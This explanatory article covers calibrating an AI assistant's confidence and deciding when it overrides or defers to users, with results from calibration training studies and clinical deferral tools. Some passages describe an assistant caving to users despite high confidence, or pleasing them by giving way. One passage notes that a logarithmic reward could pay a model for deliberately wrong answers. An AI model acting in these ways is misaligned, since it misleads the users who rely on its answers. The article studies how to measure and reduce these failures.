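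The scores were much less reliable as probabilities. On trivia questions, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an AUROC of 0.83, but its ECE was 0.255 because the scores clustered near 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned this model on correct answers and on checks of its own answers. Across seven sets of questions, average AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879 and average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. For four of these sets, the score was the probability of the chosen label instead of a self-check. The training data covered the same seven tasks, so the improvement on unfamiliar questions could be smaller.

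A longer check doesn't necessarily give a better score. Del and colleagues had models reread their full reasoning in a separate pass and judge whether each step was valid. In maths, this gave an AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.732 when the models stated their confidence with the answer. In science, it did slightly worse than stated confidence. The extra pass can take as much computation as a second sample, which raised the AUROC far more.

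### Reading the model's activations

Subramani and colleagues' ACUTE is a probe that averages the model's activations over the words of an answer and feeds the average to a random forest, a classifier that combines many simple decision trees. The forest learns from answers marked correct or incorrect to estimate whether a new one is correct. For the 30-billion-parameter model, writing a tool call took 15.75 seconds and running the forest took 0.07 milliseconds.

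One alternative to AUROC measures how useful a score is for decisions. It averages the payoff over all thresholds, on a scale where always making the right choice gets 1 and always making the wrong choice gets 0. Even a constant score can get 0.75 on this scale if the model is right half the time.

| Score for tool calls | Calibration error | Value, all thresholds | Value, thresholds above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
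| Raw probability | 0.261 | 0.510 | 0.594 |
| Platt scaling | 0.025 | 0.788 | 0.669 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.021 | 0.795 | 0.688 |
| Probe on late layers | 0.063 | 0.872 | 0.822 |

Rescaling produced most of the gain across all thresholds, but the probe was much better at the high thresholds that matter when a wrong override does more harm, even though its calibration error was larger than that of either form of rescaling. On another task, summarising scientific papers, the probe scored 0.784 and Platt scaling 0.781, so the activations added almost nothing.

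A probe can need few marked answers. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, most versions of the probe trained on 25 tool calls were more useful than two simple recalibration methods given 1,000. A developer will probably need more than 25 if the disagreements between their assistant and its users vary more than tool calls do.

### Stating confidence after reasoning

A model has more information about whether it can solve a problem after working through it than after only reading the question. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Both learned to predict how often the model would solve each problem, but one stated its confidence before reasoning and the other after answering. Stating confidence after answering raised AUROC from 0.681 to 0.793 on maths and from 0.606 to 0.840 on trivia.

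The difference was even larger in a 30-billion-parameter model, where AUROC on maths rose from 0.508 to 0.787. But the version that stated its confidence first had learned to give almost the same number every time, so part of the difference reflects failed training. That version's ECE was only 0.023, which makes it a real counterpart of score A. If a model already reasons before answering, asking for its confidence at the end takes almost no extra computation.

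Asking a model to also reason about its uncertainty is a weaker repair. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with a small Qwen2.5 model trained only to give correct answers. On questions that required facts from several passages, the average reply grew from 92 tokens to 224, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Training with a Brier-score reward

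Damani and colleagues got much larger improvements by changing the reward in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the answers with higher rewards become more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Their method, *RLCR* (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

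R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. A correct answer at 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 0.9 earns −0.81. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The expected score is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the answer's true chance of being right. That maximum is p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the score doesn't reward choosing a worse answer just because its confidence is easier to get right.

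The second property depends on the form of the penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, the model could raise its score by giving wrong answers on purpose. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0.

Over many answers, the average reward is accuracy minus the Brier score. With accuracy at 0.6, the average reward would be 0.36 for score A and 0.45 for score B. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, so the whole difference comes from B's resolution. The reward therefore rises with better discrimination as well as better calibration.

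On the questions that required several passages, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 for training on correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. The average token probability of the correctness-only model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, so a developer with access to it could have ranked answers about as well without RLCR. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, RLCR had a higher AUROC than token probability, at 0.68 against 0.60.

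In maths, RLCR's AUROC was 0.67. It rose to 0.78 when Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model before RLCR training on 500 examples that included written analyses of uncertainty, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. A separate classifier trained on the ordinary model's answers also reached 0.78 in maths, but this required training and running a second large model.

### When confidence stays on a few high values

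A model can learn from a reward only about the confidence values it states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) repeated RLCR on maths problems with Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. Before training, the model mostly stated one of a few high confidence values, whether its answer was right or wrong, and this hardly changed. Across three base models, fewer than 5% of answers had a confidence below 0.5.

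Wang and colleagues prove that training pushes the model towards or away from a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right on some question but states 0.9 in 99% of its answers and 0.3 in the other 1%. RLCR would reward 0.3 more than 0.9, but in a batch of eight answers the model has only an 8% chance of stating 0.3 at least once. The average push towards 0.3 is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated both values equally often. The model can more easily shift from one high value to another, which improves calibration on average without separating right answers from wrong ones.

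The trained model's confidence also changed little with the difficulty of the problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of maths problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

RLCR can still improve discrimination. On Wang and colleagues' maths test sets, the trained model had an AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.719 for the original. The curve may have stayed flat in training because the procedure discarded questions the model always got right or always got wrong, which are the easiest to tell apart. In Finlay and colleagues' tests, a simplified form of RLCR also raised AUROC, from 0.644 to 0.753 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.609 to 0.807 for the 30-billion-parameter model.

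Finlay and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The early estimates collapsed to a handful of values and stayed there. The team fixed this by first training the early estimate alone, until it varied enough for the reward to have an effect.

#### Spreading out the confidence first

Wang and colleagues' remedy, *CalibSFT*, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each training question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between its score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the model's success rate on that question. If the model solved a question 60% of the time, the target was 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. These targets average 0.6 across the answers, which matches the success rate, but are still higher for right answers than for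 wrong ones.

The model always solved or always failed many of the questions, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore selected 349 answers for each of 100 target values, which gave the model some practice with every level of confidence before RLCR began. The model learned the confidence for all of these answers but learned the reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it would not copy its own mistakes.

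| Training | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

The other questions, mostly trivia and reading comprehension, were unlike the training data. CalibSFT followed by RLCR gave the best result in every column, and accuracy was about two points higher than with RLCR alone. CalibSFT also improved AUROC and ECE for four other reinforcement-learning methods and helped RLCR on a small Gemma model.

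CalibSFT alone is a less reliable repair. On the unfamiliar questions it nearly halved ECE but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. Even the combined method left an ECE of 0.182 there, so its confidence would need rescaling before being compared with an override threshold. Building the training set also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues sampled about 1.8 million answers for theirs. None of these training experiments included users who disputed the answers.

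### Whether calibrating a model harms its ranking

Some training methods that improve calibration make discrimination worse. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023, first presented in 2022), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tested whether image classifiers' confidence still separated correct classifications from mistakes after calibration with popular methods. One method, *label smoothing*, trains a classifier towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. On a standard set of small photographs, it lowered one network's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.819. Other training methods lowered it less, and one, focal loss, left it almost unchanged at 0.907. Temperature scaling did not make the classifiers' mistakes easier to identify.

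They explained that these methods often reduce overconfidence by bringing average confidence into line with accuracy. This can lower confidence in correct answers as well as in mistakes, so the confidence scores of the two groups overlap more.

The same researchers also argued that calibration and ranking can improve together. They trained classifiers to reach *flat minima*, settings of the network's weights where small changes have little effect on its predictions. They expected a correct classification to be more likely to stay correct under such changes if the classifier was much more confident in it than in its mistakes. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the experiments to uneven and shifted data and again found that flat minima improved both calibration and ranking.

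Later results with language models also show no fixed trade-off between calibration and discrimination. Xie and colleagues' fine-tuning improved both AUROC and ECE, as did CalibSFT followed by RLCR. On unfamiliar questions, CalibSFT alone improved one measure and worsened the other, much as label smoothing had done for images. A developer should therefore measure AUROC again after any training meant to improve calibration. This isn't necessary after rescaling a single score with a strictly increasing function, which leaves AUROC unchanged.

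### Matching failures to repairs

Some failures require the developer to combine repairs, such as adding a second sample and then rescaling the result. If the assistant abandons answers despite high confidence in them, the fault is in its behaviour, and a better score won't correct it.

| Failure | Sign | Repair | What the repair can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong probabilities, good ranking | High ECE, high AUROC | Platt scaling or isotonic regression on marked disagreements | Separate cases that share a score |
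| Reversed ranking | AUROC well below 0.5 | Reverse the score, then rescale it | Help where only some topics are reversed |
| Weak ranking, access to text only | AUROC near 0.5, even if ECE is low | Average the agreement between samples with stated confidence | Catch errors that the model repeats confidently |
| Weak ranking, access to token probabilities | AUROC near 0.5, even if ECE is low | One-token yes/no check | Catch errors that the model doesn't recognise |
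| Weak ranking, access to activations | AUROC near 0.5, even if ECE is low | Probe trained on marked answers | Add much where activations hold little extra information |
| Confidence on a few high values | Most answers share two or three scores | CalibSFT, then RLCR | Ensure accurate probabilities on unfamiliar questions |
| Wrong probabilities for some users or topics | Low ECE overall, large gaps within a group | Multicalibration | Correct errors that no listed group reveals |
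| Caving despite high confidence | High cave rate among high-scoring answers | Steering or training, tested on cave and correction rates | Make the score more informative |

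## Setting the threshold and checking the rule in use

Even with a good confidence score, a developer has to choose a threshold and check whether the resulting rule does better than a much simpler one.

### Choosing a cut-off and testing it

The developer should set the stakes before seeing any results, because almost any rule looks good at some ratio of gain to loss. For a calibrated score, the threshold is then L / (G + L). If colleagues can't agree on how bad a wrong override is, they can settle on a range, such as a loss of 1 to 5 points, and check the rule at both ends.

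The developer then divides the marked disagreements into two sets, keeping each user's conversations together so that no user appears in both. The developer uses the first set to calibrate the score or, if the score will stay uncalibrated, to try every cut-off and keep the one that earns the most points. The developer uses the second set only to measure how many points the finished rule earns, without adjusting the rule.

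The points a cut-off earns on the cases used to choose it tend to overstate how well it will do on new ones. Suppose a score is unrelated to correctness, the assistant is right in 60% of disagreements, and a right override gains 1 point while a wrong one loses 2. Each override then loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant should never override. But a developer who tried every cut-off on 100 disagreements would still find one that earned a total of about 4 points on average, because a few right answers happened to have the highest scores. On new cases, overrides made with that cut-off would still lose 0.2 points each on average.

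Finally, the developer compares the rule with always deferring, always overriding, and overriding at random in the same share of cases. The random comparison shows whether any gain comes from which cases the score picks or only from how many. The comparisons matter because combining people and AI often fails to help. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 370 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

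### Net benefit

Medical statisticians judge diagnostic tests by *net benefit*, which suits override rules too. It is the share of cases with a right override, minus the share with a wrong one multiplied by the harm of a wrong override relative to the gain from a right one:

net benefit = right overrides / N − (wrong overrides / N) × t / (1 − t)

The factor t / (1 − t) equals L / G, so it is 2 at a threshold of 2/3. With score B, the assistant makes 450 right overrides and 50 wrong ones in 1,000 disagreements, so the net benefit is 0.45 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.35. This is equivalent to 35 right overrides and no wrong ones per 100 disagreements. Always deferring has a net benefit of zero.

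| Loss from a wrong override | Always override | Random half | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| 5 | −1.40 | −0.70 | 0.20 |

B has its highest net benefit in the first row, but it improves least on the simple rules there, because always overriding is almost as good. At a loss of 2 points, the best simple rule is always deferring, and B's net benefit is 0.35 higher.

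ECE and AUROC don't include the stakes, so score A can match B on ECE, and score C can match B on AUROC, yet both can earn far fewer points than B. Net benefit measures that difference directly. It needs only the decisions and their outcomes, so it also works for a rule without a numerical score. It doesn't show why a rule does badly, so the developer still needs the other tests.

### How many disagreements the test needs

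On a test set of 500 disagreements, B's net benefit of 0.35 would have a 95% interval from about 0.29 to 0.41. That is enough to show that the rule does better than always deferring, but smaller groups are harder to judge because their intervals would be wider.

The assistant was right in 60 of its 100 disagreements with specialists on topic X. The standard error of a share p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p) / n), which is 0.049 here. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.60, from about 0.50 to 0.70. This range includes the threshold of 2/3, so the developer can't tell whether overriding specialists gains or loses points.

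To separate 0.60 from 0.67, the interval must extend no more than d = 0.067 either way, which requires

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² ≈ 210 cases

Even this is optimistic, because if the true accuracy is 0.60, the measured accuracy will be above 0.60 about half the time, and the interval will then include 2/3 again. For an 80% chance that the interval excludes 2/3, the developer needs about 400 cases. If a tenth of disagreements are with specialists, the developer has to collect about 4,000 disagreements but mark only the 400 with specialists.

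The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 clinicians diagnose the same 100 ear images, first alone and three months later with an AI's predictions. The first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, but only 76 of these were by professors. The published accuracies imply that the AI was right in 61 or 62 of the 76, or about 81%. The formula gives an interval from 72% to 90%, but the 76 cases are not independent, because all three professors saw the same images. The AI was wrong on only five of those images, and a different five could have given a very different figure.

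While the evidence on specialists is unclear, the assistant should defer to them. Overriding them would lose 0.2 points per case at the measured accuracy and 0.49 at the bottom of the interval, and would gain 0.09 at the top. Hedging is better than deferring under the values used earlier for a hedged reply, because it breaks even at an accuracy of 0.5. The developer can record the assistant's own answer in every case, including those where it defers, and check later whether it was right.

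### CoDoC: learning when to rely on a clinician

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, addresses the problem of choosing a cut-off from few cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes this earlier work, which involves image classifiers that look for signs of disease in X-rays, and no conversation. CoDoC was built to work with a diagnostic model that a hospital can't alter. For each past case, it needs only the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.

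CoDoC sorts past cases into four groups by whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician thought so. It estimates how the model's scores are distributed in each group and smooths the four distributions so that a few odd cases can't create sharp jumps. It then uses these distributions to calculate, for each possible score, whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right, with a weight for how much missed disease matters compared with false alarms. It defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician has the advantage. The researchers chose the amount of smoothing on a second set of cases and tested the result on a third.

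Smoothing made almost no difference compared with a plain search for the best cut-offs when there were plenty of cases. With fewer than 1,000, CoDoC did better than the plain search on new cases, because many cut-offs fitted the small set equally well and the search gave no good way to choose among them.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers found and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared. The British tests covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer. Two readers normally examine each British mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary. Where CoDoC has two rows, the researchers set it to favour either sensitivity or specificity.

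| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| UK: model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| UK: first reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| UK: double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
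| US: a different model alone | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| US: single reader | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| CoDoC with US single reader | 96.7% | 90.9% |

With double reading, CoDoC also reduced the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. In the American test, the model alone was much worse than the reader, but its score could still be used to identify cases where it could be trusted. That test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would lower sensitivity by about three points.

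CoDoC didn't always help. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, it improved three of five commercial models, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points, but not the two strongest. To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it to the test cases themselves. Even then, it hardly beat the models alone. A developer can run the same check before collecting more data, because if the best rule fitted to the test cases gains little, no rule fitted to other data and using the same score will gain more on those cases.

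All these results come from past records, and the clinicians never saw CoDoC in use. CoDoC also decided whether to consult them before receiving their opinion, whereas an assistant facing an objection already has the user's opinion.

### AI Consult: interrupting clinicians in Kenya

AI Consult contradicts clinicians while they work. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built the tool to check the notes of clinical officers, who treat most primary care patients in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 20,589 visits to clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to clinicians who didn't. OpenAI, whose older model GPT-4o runs the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

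Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or medication, the model reads the notes and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow rings a bell that the clinician may ignore, much like a hedged reply. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they may keep their original decision. Penda first ran the check when patients left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

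The prompt sets the threshold for a red alert in words, without using a confidence score. It defines each colour and gives examples, and Penda adjusted the definitions and examples after trying them in its clinics. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because a clinician can't make a sound diagnosis without them. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' work too much, so Penda made that threshold more lenient.

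For clinicians who did not have the tool, Penda ran it in *shadow mode*, where the model checked their notes and the system recorded the colours without showing them. Any developer can use shadow mode to learn how often a rule would override people and how often it would be right before anyone sees an objection.

Independent physicians then looked for errors in a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. The first three columns of figures below give the share of visits with an error, grouped by the last colour the model returned. The final column compares clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't.

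| | Red | Yellow | Green | Fewer errors with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% | 12.7% |

The colours separated good decisions from bad ones for history, diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. If a red alert about a diagnosis is justified 46% of the time, interrupting is worthwhile as long as the harm from a needless pop-up is less than about 0.86 times the benefit of a justified one. That seems likely for a pop-up that takes seconds to dismiss. However, visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

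In a later randomised trial with more than 9,600 patients, the tool improved clinical decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. ReachMD reports treatment failure rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it.

The trial was too small to detect a modest improvement. Epocrates reports that, with so few failures, this would take more than 100,000 patients. By the usual formula, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8% would take about 146,000. Rare successes also barely change the average. For example, one clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Developers of an override rule will usually have to measure the quality of answers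 instead, and should not present better answers as proof that people's lives improved.

### Changes in wording, users and models

A rule that passed its tests can fail later because its scores or its users have changed. Scores can change with the wording of the instructions. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten kinds of confidence score on 11 language models by rephrasing the instructions without changing the question or the meaning of the answer. Most scores changed little. For a yes/no self-check, the standard deviation across wordings averaged 0.05 on science questions. But with that much variation, about a quarter of rewordings would push a score of 0.70 below the 2/3 threshold and reverse the decision. The rewordings were also mild, such as "provide an answer to the question" for "answer the question", and real users' wording varies far more.

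The same tests exposed a worse fault, which is that most confidence scores hardly changed when a model gave two answers with different meanings to the same question. Stated confidence differed by only 3 to 7 percentage points more between different answers than between two phrasings of the same answer. Such a score mainly reflects how hard the question is. Xia and colleagues simulated a score that depended only on the question's difficulty, and it still had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

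When the assistant and the user disagree, they are answering the same question, so a score that depends only on the question can't show which answer is right. A developer can check for this problem without labeled cases by scoring both answers the same way. If the two scores are nearly always equal, the rule is detecting hard questions rather than wrong answers.

A change in the mix of users can do as much damage. Suppose specialists account for 300 of the 500 disagreements on topic X instead of 100, and the assistant's accuracy against each kind of user stays the same. The assistant is then right in 375 of the 500. Score B is still 0.9 for all of them, but net benefit over the 1,000 disagreements falls from 0.35 to 0.125. The share of overrides doesn't change, so a developer who monitors only that share won't notice the drop.

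A falling disagreement rate can be a warning to contradict users less, because it may mean that more experts are using the assistant. In Yi and colleagues' data, the AI disagreed with professors in 25% of assessments and with junior residents in 47%.

Retuning the rule on labelled cases from the new users can restore its performance. When Dvijotham and colleagues took the British mammography model to an American screening centre, its accuracy dropped. After they retuned CoDoC on local cases, the combination of model and readers still had specificity 3.2 points higher than the local readers alone, at similar sensitivity.

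Model updates are harder to judge because most answers stay the same, which makes the changed ones easy to miss. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of open models saved at different points in training and looks separately at questions that one version answered correctly and another wrongly. The table gives AUROC for a seven-billion-parameter model on trivia questions.

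| Confidence score | All questions | Questions whose correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from an older version | 0.832–0.839 | 0.500 |
| Agreement among the model's own answers | 0.884 | 0.733 |
| Trained on older versions | 0.880 | 0.748 |
| Trained on the versions tested | 0.890 | 0.795 |

If a developer kept the old scores after an update, the overall AUROC would still be respectable, but the scores would be useless on every question where the update made a difference. Recomputing agreement worked much better, though not as well as the overall figure suggests. These versions differed by a large amount of training, so a routine update may have a smaller effect.

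Returning to an older model can be riskier than moving to a newer one. A score trained on a model 10% of the way through its training had an AUROC of 0.870 on the finished model, while one trained on the finished model reached only 0.671 on the early version. After any change of model, the developer should run the marked disagreements again and look first at the answers that changed.

### Missing answers and ignored objections

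All these checks depend on knowing who was right, and in most conversations nobody finds out. Users' later behaviour is a poor substitute. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge their care partly by whether they get the medicine they expect. An assistant that gives way to its users may please them in the same way.

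Expert markers disagree too. When two physicians judged the same Penda visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance. Marking errors pull measured accuracy towards 50%. If markers get one verdict in ten wrong, an assistant that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 82% of the time. Dropping disputed cases can instead inflate measured accuracy. Yi and colleagues kept only images on which two specialists agreed, and they warn that this may have removed difficult cases and made both the AI and the clinicians look better.

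A developer should therefore have experts mark a random sample of disagreements, and have two experts mark some of them. The sample must include cases where the assistant deferred, because marking only the overrides would miss the cases where it was wrong to defer.

Users can also learn to ignore objections. During AI Consult's first weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in shadow mode, where clinicians saw no alerts. Penda made the tool faster, coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The rate then fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in shadow mode. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3%, which could have been chance, to 12.7%.

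However, a target for resolved alerts also rewards clinicians for obeying wrong ones. Physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis. Measuring separately how often users accept right and wrong objections is safer. Yi and colleagues' figures imply that professors switched to the AI's diagnosis in about 78% of the disagreements where it was right and 14% of those where it was wrong. Junior residents switched in about 83% of the disagreements where it was right and between 36% and 53% of those where it was wrong. If both rates fall over time, users are ignoring the assistant, and a net benefit calculated from its answers overstates the good it does. If both rise, users may be trusting it too much.

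False alarms are a likely reason for users to ignore an assistant's warnings, especially when the problem it warns about is rare. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) studied DrAid, a chest X-ray tool used at a Vietnamese hospital. DrAid detected 98% of cases of consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces, and raised false alarms in 2% of patients without it. But fewer than 2% of patients had the condition, so more than half of the alarms were false.

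Sanchez and colleagues propose a second opinion when the radiologist rejects an urgent finding on which the AI's prediction seems trustworthy. The second reader would answer a neutral question, such as whether the patient has a collapsed lung, without knowing what the AI or the first radiologist thought. In their simulation, the redesigned system reduced radiologists' workload by 4.8% even with second readings for 5% of urgent disagreements, though the researchers estimated the time for each task themselves. A developer could send some of an assistant's confident disagreements with users to an expert in the same way. The expert's answers would also provide labelled cases for the next test of the rule.
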